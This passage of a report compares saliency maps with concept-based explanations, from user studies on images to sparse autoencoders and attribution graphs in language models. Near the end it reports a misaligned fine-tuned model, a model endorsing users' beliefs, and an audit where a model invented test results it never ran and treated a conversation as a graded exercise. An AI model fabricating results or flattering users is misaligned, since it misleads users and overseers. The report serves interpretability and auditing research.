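The other methods also produced false alarms. In the dog-breed task, the researchers compared the *sound* network's maps of tagged pictures with the ideal map for a network that relies on the tag. With the plain gradient, the similarity was 0.76 for the sound network and 0.71 for the faulty one. An engineer looking at these maps would have had no reason to suspect one network more than the other.

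In the tests for unknown shortcuts, the gradient-based maps of the two networks were only weakly similar. An engineer could seldom use that difference to detect a shortcut, because engineers normally have one network and no sound version to compare it with. Two sound networks can also have rather different maps if they start from different random seeds, as the study of electrocardiograms found. A difference between maps of untagged X-rays would also not reveal that a network relied on a tag.

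Adebayo and colleagues conclude that, to confirm a suspected shortcut with a saliency map, the analyst needs an image that contains the shortcut and must explain the class linked to it. A map of an untagged X-ray, or a map for another class, may look normal.

### Testing the same networks with concepts

TCAV gave a similar result. When the researchers supplied pictures of the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores showed that the faulty networks depended on that concept. TCAV also raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, since its scores for sound networks did not indicate that those networks relied on the planted signals.

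TCAV had trouble with the blurred background even when the researchers tested it directly. This is disappointing because blur had seemed to suit concept scores better than saliency maps. The experiment used one kind of blur, applied only to the background, so TCAV may still do better with an X-ray that is blurred all over.

To imitate an engineer who does not suspect the shortcut, the researchers tested the bone-age networks only for ordinary clinical concepts, the parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores for the faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly, so they did not reveal the shortcut. A test with so few concepts can easily miss a real difference, but the conclusion is plausible because there is little reason to expect a score for "wrist" to change in a recognisable way when a network has also learned to read a tag.

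Automatic discovery could in principle fill this gap, because nobody has to think of the tag beforehand. Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE's segmentation step, which isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures they tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur. ACE cannot score a concept that its segments don't contain. Methods that work on crops or directly on activations don't have this weakness, but the experiment did not include them.

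### Deciding whether to recommend a network

The same study asked 200 people to judge networks that recognise dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model or knew the subject well, and 52 had no familiarity with it. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw TCAV scores, and some saw the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. Adebayo and colleagues warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. Everyone then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

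The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who used TCAV conclusively rejected the faulty network, and only when given a warning (median of 2). This study is the most direct evidence that concept scores can be more useful than saliency maps, because it tested both on the same task.

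The other columns make the advantage look smaller. People rated the faulty network one point below the sound one whether they used SmoothGrad or TCAV, with or without a warning, so the two kinds of explanation separated the networks equally well by this measure. People with TCAV scores and a warning rated both networks more strictly, which put the faulty one below the midpoint of the scale. This strictness is useful in practice because someone who has to approve a network usually sees only one, but it also lowered their rating of the sound network from 4 to 3.

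Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and some of these differences may be due to chance. The control group with a warning rated the faulty network above the sound one, which makes little sense. The participants also had no stake in the decision, and engineers can't usually expect a warning about possible shortcuts.

An earlier study of a similar question was less favourable to concepts. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with artificial images in which the designers knew which attributes biased the network. Participants identified those attributes no better with concept-based or counterfactual explanations than with no explanation.

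### Predicting the network's output

People who understand how a network decides should be able to predict what it will do with a new picture. Testing their predictions avoids a weakness of ratings, which is that people can like an explanation or trust a network without having learned anything correct about how the network works.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave the test to 64 people. The network detected 20 kinds of object in everyday photographs. For each of 14 new photographs, participants had to predict whether it would detect a cat or a horse. They first studied 12 similar photographs, including some in which the network had missed the animal or detected one that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps of these examples, made with LRP. All participants earned an extra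 50 pence for each correct answer.

Participants who saw saliency maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference was less than one extra correct answer per person and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The maps did influence which features people thought the network responded to. But a participant might notice that the network responded to a horse's legs and still not know whether it would recognise a horse standing behind a fence.

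Colin and colleagues developed the idea into a standard benchmark with 1,150 participants. Each person first studies a set of pictures with the network's prediction and an explanation for each, then predicts the network's output on new pictures without explanations. Hiding the explanations at this stage matters because an explanation can reveal the answer without teaching the person anything about the network, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example.

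There are three sessions, and the *utility score* compares the accuracy of people who studied explanations with that of people who studied only the pictures and predictions:

utility = average accuracy with explanations / average accuracy without

Suppose people reach 82.5% accuracy with Grad-CAM and 61.6% without explanations. The utility of Grad-CAM is then 82.5/61.6 = 1.34. A utility of 1 means the explanations made no difference, and a utility below 1 means people did worse with them. A control group received maps of what stands out in the picture, computed without the network, to check whether any coloured map would help by making people look more carefully.

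The benchmark has three tasks, each with two possible answers. In the first, the network separates huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it sorts leaves that non-experts struggle to tell apart. In the third, it separates two species of fox and misclassifies half of the pictures in the set.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Fel and colleagues later used this benchmark to test their own method, CRAFT, and its predecessor ACE. Some people saw CRAFT's concepts together with a map of where each one appeared, and others saw only the concepts.

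| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map computed without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
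| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

In a task with pictures of huskies and wolves, people who studied CRAFT's concepts and maps predicted the network's output correctly 94% of the time, compared with 82% for Grad-CAM. The network's rule was simple but unexpected, since the animal hardly mattered. A saliency map can highlight the ground in picture after picture and still leave the viewer to work out that snow is the common element, while a row of snowy crops makes this obvious.

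Concepts alone scored only slightly higher than the best saliency map, however. CRAFT without maps scored 1.38 and Grad-CAM scored 1.34, a difference of about two percentage points in accuracy. Colin and colleagues tested around 30 people in each group, so a gap this small could easily be chance. Most of CRAFT's lead came from combining concepts with their locations. ACE, the other concept method, did no better than Integrated Gradients. How the concepts are found therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice between concepts and pixels.

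Fel and colleagues report saliency scores identical to those from the original benchmark, so the concept groups must have been recruited later. Differences between the participants could account for part of any gap between the two sets of results. They are unlikely to explain a lead as large as CRAFT's in the first task, but they could easily explain the difference on leaves between CRAFT's score of 1.15 and the 1.13 scored by two saliency methods.

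None of the explanations helped people predict the network's answers for the foxes. CRAFT's users were right about 52% of the time, compared with 60% for people without explanations. This may be because the network misclassified about half of the pictures, so someone who always named the true species would match its answer only about half the time. An explanation that made the two species easier to tell apart could therefore lower a person's score.

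This failure matters because people often want an explanation when a network makes mistakes. In the "shovel" example, the astronaut's trousers convincingly explained one error after the fact, but the fox task suggests that such explanations don't necessarily help people predict the next error.

Colin and colleagues also checked whether faithfulness measures could have predicted which saliency maps would be useful, and none of the measures they tried did. Measures of how complicated a map looked, or how hard it was to tell what feature it showed, better predicted where the explanations would fail. A developer therefore can't substitute a good deletion score for a user study. A user study can't replace a faithfulness measure either, because a study with two classes and a few dozen pictures may not reveal that an explanation is wrong about the rest of the network.

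### How many concepts people can use

A concept explanation can be too long to use even if it names every property that matters. Ramaswamy and colleagues give an example in which 37 concepts explain the prediction "bedroom". A bed adds 4.2 to the score, a coffee table subtracts 1.5, a sofa subtracts 1.3, and so on down to a flower, which subtracts 0.1.

One study tested how well 125 people could use lists of concepts to judge what a network had predicted. Three groups worked with 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively. For each of ten pictures, participants marked the concepts they could see. The software added up the corresponding scores for four possible classes, and the participants chose the class they thought the network had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

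| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visible concepts that people marked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per picture | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Correct predictions | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last row uses the class with the highest total from each person's marks as that person's answer. The researchers chose pictures for which the correct marks always give the network's prediction, so a person who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The shortfall of about 35 percentage points therefore came from mistakes in recognising concepts. If someone overlooks the bed in a bedroom, the "bedroom" total drops by 4.2, and many smaller contributions from other items cannot make up for it.

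People with eight concepts did slightly better than people with example pictures, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The gap was 5 points, with a standard error of about 7, because individual results varied widely and each group had about 31 people. People also took less time with the example pictures. Example pictures seem to compete well with saliency maps too. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which saliency maps were no more effective than the most similar training pictures. A test that compares an explanation only with no explanation may therefore overstate how useful the explanation is.

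Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. The evidence for a limit is that people took more time and missed more concepts when explanations were longer, and that they preferred shorter ones. The accuracy of people's predictions doesn't support a particular limit, because it was about the same with 8, 16 and 32 concepts. In a second part of the study, participants saw how an explanation's accuracy grew with its length and chose the version they liked best. Eighty-two percent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64.

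The participants were members of the public with little knowledge of machine learning. The researchers acknowledge that an engineer looking for a fault may accept a longer list. A related result suggests that the difficulty is not limited to pictures. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues with 1,250 people, who predicted the output of a simple weighted sum better when it had two inputs than when it had eight. An explanation based on a sparse autoencoder with thousands of directions needs to select the few that matter for the question.

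Nobody in this study saw a saliency map, so it cannot show whether concepts are better than maps. The study also tested the general form of the explanation, a weighted sum of concepts that people mark by hand. If software detected the concepts, people would not have to find them, but they would have to trust the software's detections.

### Recognising a concept and predicting the network

Many user studies of concept methods test only whether people can recognise the concepts. This is easier than predicting the network's output, and people who can do one can't necessarily do the other. In the original study of ACE, people almost always spotted the segment that did not belong to a concept. Yet in the fox task, people who studied ACE's concepts predicted the network's output less accurately than people who had no explanation. The contrast is large, although the two studies used different networks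 and classes.

Fel and colleagues gave a similar odd-one-out test to 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other volunteers. Participants saw five crops from the same class and had to pick the one that belonged to a different concept. The experts were right 70% of the time and the others 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. When CRAFT had split a concept into sub-concepts, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, though only the increase for non-experts was statistically significant. The test confirms that most of the crops look as if they belong together, but it does not involve the network's output.

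In 2026, Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx with 58 participants. Each person saw a picture with one concept highlighted and had to match it to one of five sets of examples from the same class. They chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD, where guessing would give 20%. They also found more of ConEx's concepts recognisable. The matching results are good evidence that ConEx's highlighted regions match its example pictures. But participants did not have to predict the network's output, and the study did not include an ordinary saliency map.

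In 2025, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable FaCT's concepts were on a five-point scale. For each concept, the volunteers saw the ten pictures that activated it most, and some also saw a heatmap of where the concept appeared. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts well above the channels of a similar network without a sparse autoencoder.

The heatmaps helped most with concepts from early layers, where ratings rose by about half a point on average. Some of these concepts became clear only with the map, including an upward curve, which is hard to guess from ten photographs of unrelated objects. However, the researchers measured this increase on concepts that had received low ratings without a heatmap. Some of those ratings were probably low by chance, so a second group of volunteers would tend to rate such concepts higher even if the heatmaps did nothing.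 Each version of a concept also had only about four raters, because the 38 people were spread over ten groups.

The result still fits the benchmark with huskies and wolves, where CRAFT's maps added to the benefit of its concepts. In both studies, people who could see what a concept looked like also gained from seeing where it was. Researchers could test ConEx and FaCT on that benchmark to find out whether the same holds when people have to predict the network's output.

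### Studies with clinicians

Most of these participants were online workers or volunteers who judged pictures of animals and everyday objects. Doctors know more about their images, have less time, and bear the consequences of a mistake. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which healthcare professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. They found 51 such studies and rejected 90 other papers after a full reading because no healthcare professional had evaluated the explanations.

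In several of the 51 studies, concept-based and example-based explanations were associated with better opinions of the system and better results on objective measures. Saliency maps and other attribution methods more often improved clinicians' opinions, but their effects on decisions and on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, were less clear. If doctors trusted a system more but judged it no better, they would be more likely to follow its mistakes.

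The review favours concept-based explanations, but its evidence is weak, and Ud Din and colleagues call the field methodologically fragile. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however good its design. The studies it compares also involved different diseases, networks and doctors. A concept method might do well because its developers worked more closely with clinicians, or because they chose a disease whose signs already have names. To rule out these other causes, a trial would have to give doctors different kinds of explanation for the same network's predictions.

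The way an explanation is displayed can also affect such a trial. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), two dermatologists helped design explanations for a skin cancer classifier. They objected that the usual rainbow-coloured heatmap covered the lesion, which forced them to switch between the map and the original photograph. The final design combined text with visual elements and included the classifier's confidence. A study that compares named features with an overlaid heatmap may therefore partly measure how well the doctors could see the lesion. Showing the original photograph next to every explanation would remove this difference.

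## Applying the comparison to language models

A language model takes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, as input instead of pixels. It computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. To generate a longer answer, the model selects a token using these logits, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answers "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital.

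### Scoring the tokens of one sentence

Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and the token's attribution score is usually the sum of the scores for those numbers. Suppose "Dallas" has the embedding (0.5, −1) and the derivatives of the "Austin" logit with respect to these numbers are 2 and −1. With gradient times input, "Dallas" scores 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. If "capital" scores 1.5, "state" 0.4 and the other tokens almost nothing, the text version of a saliency map shows "Dallas" and "capital" in the strongest colours.

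Deletion tests of token scores have the same weakness as those for pixels, because the deleted tokens have to be replaced with something. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the highest-scoring tokens with whitespace and measures how far accuracy falls. On a set of hateful posts, Integrated Gradients did well on this test by picking out a few explicit insults, but it missed less obvious words that mattered in context. A moderator who saw only the insults highlighted might wrongly conclude that the model was a simple word filter.

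Longer answers add another problem because each generated token has its own map. An answer of 200 tokens has 200 maps, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that noise can accumulate across them. Token attribution is still improving. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) introduced gradient methods that beat older ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset in tests that removed tokens.

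Better scores would not show whether Claude used the fact that Dallas is in Texas, because "Texas" is not in the sentence. One model might work out "Texas" first, while another might have memorised "Austin" as the answer whenever "Dallas" and "capital" appear together. If the two models give the same output for every input, their gradients are also the same, and so are their token scores. This property counted in favour of Integrated Gradients over DeepLIFT earlier, but here it means that the user cannot tell from the scores whether the model worked out "Texas" or memorised the answer.

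### Looking for a concept in the activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a named concept from a model's activations. To look for "Texas", an analyst could collect sentences about Texas and about other states, train a linear probe to tell them apart, and apply it to the Dallas sentence. As in the first half of TCAV, the analyst has to choose the concept in advance, and detecting it does not show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers often *steer* the model by adding the concept's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, and observing how the output changes.

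Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find concepts without requiring researchers to name them first. Researchers call these internal concepts *features*, but this report calls them "learned features" from here on to distinguish them from input features. Another language model usually describes each learned feature based on texts that activate it.

Attribution can then score learned features instead of tokens. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, did this at OpenAI with a model that had been trained to give inaccurate health information and had started to misbehave on other subjects as well. Their score for a learned feature with direction d is

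score = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at one token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the log-loss, which rises as the model's answer becomes less probable. The formula is gradient times input with the average activation as the reference. If g · d = −0.5 and (a − ā) · d = 2, the score is 1, so resetting the feature to its average would raise the log-loss by about 1. A feature with g · d = −3 would affect the answer more if it changed by the same amount, but it scores 0 if it is already at its average.

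Learned features are shared across prompts, so their scores can be averaged. Word scores can't be averaged by position, because the seventh word of one prompt is unrelated to the seventh word of another. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared 35 pairs of good and bad answers, each pair from the same prompt, and kept the 100 features whose scores differed most. Steering with these features changed the model's behaviour more, on average, than steering with features chosen for being more active in the misbehaving model than in a normal one.

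The top feature was associated with words such as "outrage" and "screaming", and steering a well-behaved model towards it increased misaligned behaviour by 53%. The same feature ranked first in a second study, of a model that wrongly endorsed users' beliefs. Few analysts would have thought to train a probe for it. However, the score is an approximation, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that it is poor where the output has levelled off, so it also has the saturation problem.

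### How an attribution graph is made

An *attribution graph* follows learned features from layer to layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one in these steps:

1. Train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. The substitute resembles an SAE, but it predicts what these layers will output instead of rebuilding their input. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it has up to 30 million learned features.
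2. Run one prompt and add back whatever the substitute gets wrong. These corrections are *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret.
3. Hold the attention weights, and the factors that rescale activations, at their values for this prompt.
4. Draw an arrow from each active feature to the later features and logits it affects. The arrow's weight is the feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection.
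5. Remove the features and arrows that have little influence on the output.

Because of steps 2 and 3, the weights of the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input before its threshold is applied. If "Texas" has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to "say Austin", its arrow has a weight of 1.5. An arrow of weight 1 from "say a capital" would bring the total input to "say Austin" to 2.5. Step 5 typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, and the remaining graph explains about a fifth less of the behaviour. People then group related features and name the groups.

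### From Dallas to Austin

In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the Dallas sentence, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Separately, features for "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed "say Austin", which raises the logit of "Austin". Arrows also run directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a memorised shortcut seems to work alongside the two-step route.

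The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the same features in Claude itself:

| Change to Claude's activations | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and Claude names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Claude's answer is no longer a capital |
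| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Claude answers "Sacramento" |

The last test is the most convincing because the "California" features came from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the graph predicted a specific new answer that no token in the Dallas sentence suggests. Some replacement features had to be activated more strongly, particularly those for places that are not US states, so the "Texas" step may be partly specialised for states.

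A model can also represent words it plans to write before it writes them. Claude wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing "rabbit" there made Claude write a different second line ending in "habit". A token map for the word "rabbit" might highlight the line break, but it could not show that candidate rhymes were represented there. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

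### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and even those graphs cover only a small fraction of what the model computes. The estimate is subjective, but it suggests that many answers will not yield a clear graph.

One reason is that the substitute is inexact. In a small 18-layer model, replacing the MLP layers without any corrections preserved the most likely next token for 50% of prompts. This was a hard test because Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs match exactly, but this match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the substitute works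 the same way as the model.

Interventions are better evidence. In one set of tests, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature from the model. But when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the model and in its corrected substitute, the effects were fairly similar one layer later and diverged in later layers, so a long chain of arrows in the graph is less trustworthy than a short one.

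The substitute can also shorten the chain. In one example, a graph built from a separate substitute for each layer showed features for "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" reinforcing each other over several layers. The graph from the usual substitute, which lets a feature write directly to all later layers, did not show this exchange. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

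### Sparse autoencoders on random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) adapted the random-weights test for saliency maps to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each of 100 features from each SAE, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new examples really activated the feature.

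Heap and colleagues scored these judgements by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct example ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but the two were easier to tell apart in the smaller models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random noise that changed every time a word appeared, and the score fell to nearly 0.5.

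SAEs can get good description scores on random networks because even a random layer turns the embedding of a word such as "Texas" into a consistent pattern of activations. An SAE can find that pattern, and "the word Texas" describes it accurately. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while features from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Their results show that a good average description score is not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, though they do not claim that SAEs fail on trained models.

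### Simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with methods that need less compute, both at detecting a concept and at steering a model towards it. It tests 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models, with 144 training texts per concept. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the output expresses the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads as fluent text. An output that fails completely on any of the three scores 0.

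| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.426 | – |
| Gradient times input | 0.246 | – |

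Wu and colleagues blame part of the SAEs' poor result on the feature descriptions, which a language model wrote and which often name particular words rather than broader ideas. The benchmark took its concepts from these descriptions, which might have been expected to favour SAEs. The table supports their explanation, since choosing the feature with labelled texts, which the other trained methods also used, removed most of the gap in detection, though it did not improve steering.

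The probe was almost the best detector but steered worse than the SAE features. This fits the earlier finding with timestamps on skin photographs. Counting words detected the concepts nearly as well as the best methods, so many of them must have been recognisable from vocabulary alone. A test with concepts that the text leaves unstated, such as an unstated "Texas", would be more informative about a model's internal representations.

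Wu and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to a classifier trained on the model's activations, then used the token scores to judge whether a text contained the concept. Attribution methods are not designed to compare the presence of a concept across texts, so their low scores in this test do not settle the comparison between tokens and concepts either.

### The case for sparse autoencoders

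Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the steering result. When they used labelled data to select and describe SAE features, the features steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of retraining that needs little compute. LoRA scored 0.615 in the original benchmark, well above the SAE features but below prompting. The improvement suggests that *AxBench* underestimated what the learned directions can do, although needing labels removes part of the reason for using an SAE.

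Lindsey and colleagues agree that a linear probe may be enough to test a hypothesis once somebody has one, but they expect finding the right hypothesis to be harder. A benchmark that supplies the concept doesn't test that step. This is a fair objection, and the "outrage" feature is a good example of a discovery that an analyst might not have guessed. The objection would be stronger with a count of the problems SAEs find that people using simpler tools miss in the same amount of time.

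### Tokens and concepts on the same task

Studies that use both token scores and concepts to explain the same language model predictions are hard to find. *LIBERTy* (2026) notes that most evaluations focus on token-level explanations and that concept-based ones lack benchmarks for systematic comparison.

The closest recent comparison is *SAE-Audit* (2026), which predicts whether clinical trials will be completed. One system adds up weighted SAE concepts and reports the five largest contributions. Two language models make a prediction and quote passages from the trial's protocol as evidence. On 250 protocols, the researchers deleted the cited passages, or kept only those passages, and measured how much each system's prediction changed. By these measures, the concept explanations were more faithful than the quotations.

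This is a useful warning about the reasons a language model gives for its own predictions, but the quotations are not token attribution scores. The explanations also concerned predictions from different systems, so part of the advantage may come from the simpler predictor. Running both Integrated Gradients and the concept scores on that predictor would separate the effect of the explanation method from the effect of the predictor.

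Other studies combine attribution with concepts. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP and Integrated Gradients to SAE features, then removes or steers those features to check the scores. The scores appeared more faithful under some kinds of edit than others, so an analyst who plans to remove a feature should test removal. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds the concepts into the model, as concept bottlenecks do for images. Each output logit is the exact sum of contributions from known concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. If these are 3, 1.5 and 0.5 for a logit of 5, the known concepts account for 60% of it, and the unnamed concepts and remainder account for the other 40%.

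### Use at AI companies

In their published work, OpenAI and Anthropic have examined model misbehaviour mainly by analysing learned features and other information in activations, rather than by highlighting parts of the prompt. In February 2026, Anthropic reported experimenting with attribution graphs and SAE features when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 for unwanted behaviour.

By September, the company was also using a *natural language autoencoder*, which turns the activation at one token into a written description. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator used this tool on transcripts that monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. The investigator looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written, and people reviewed the patterns it found.

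In one coding session, the model reported that its second strategy "wins decisively" in test runs. The tool described the activations at those words as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary", which is easy to confirm because the session had no tools for running code. In another case, the tool described a long conversation with a distressed user as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. This description is harder to check, but it has some support, since the model briefly considered in its visible reasoning much later whether the conversation was a test.

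A fluent description is even easier to mistake for the model's reasoning than a one-word concept name, and two examples are too few to show how often the tool is wrong. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* takes a similar view of the Jacobian lens, another Anthropic tool, which searches the activations for words that the model is working with but has not output. The reviewer expects it to suggest hypotheses an auditor might have missed, but also to produce many false positives.
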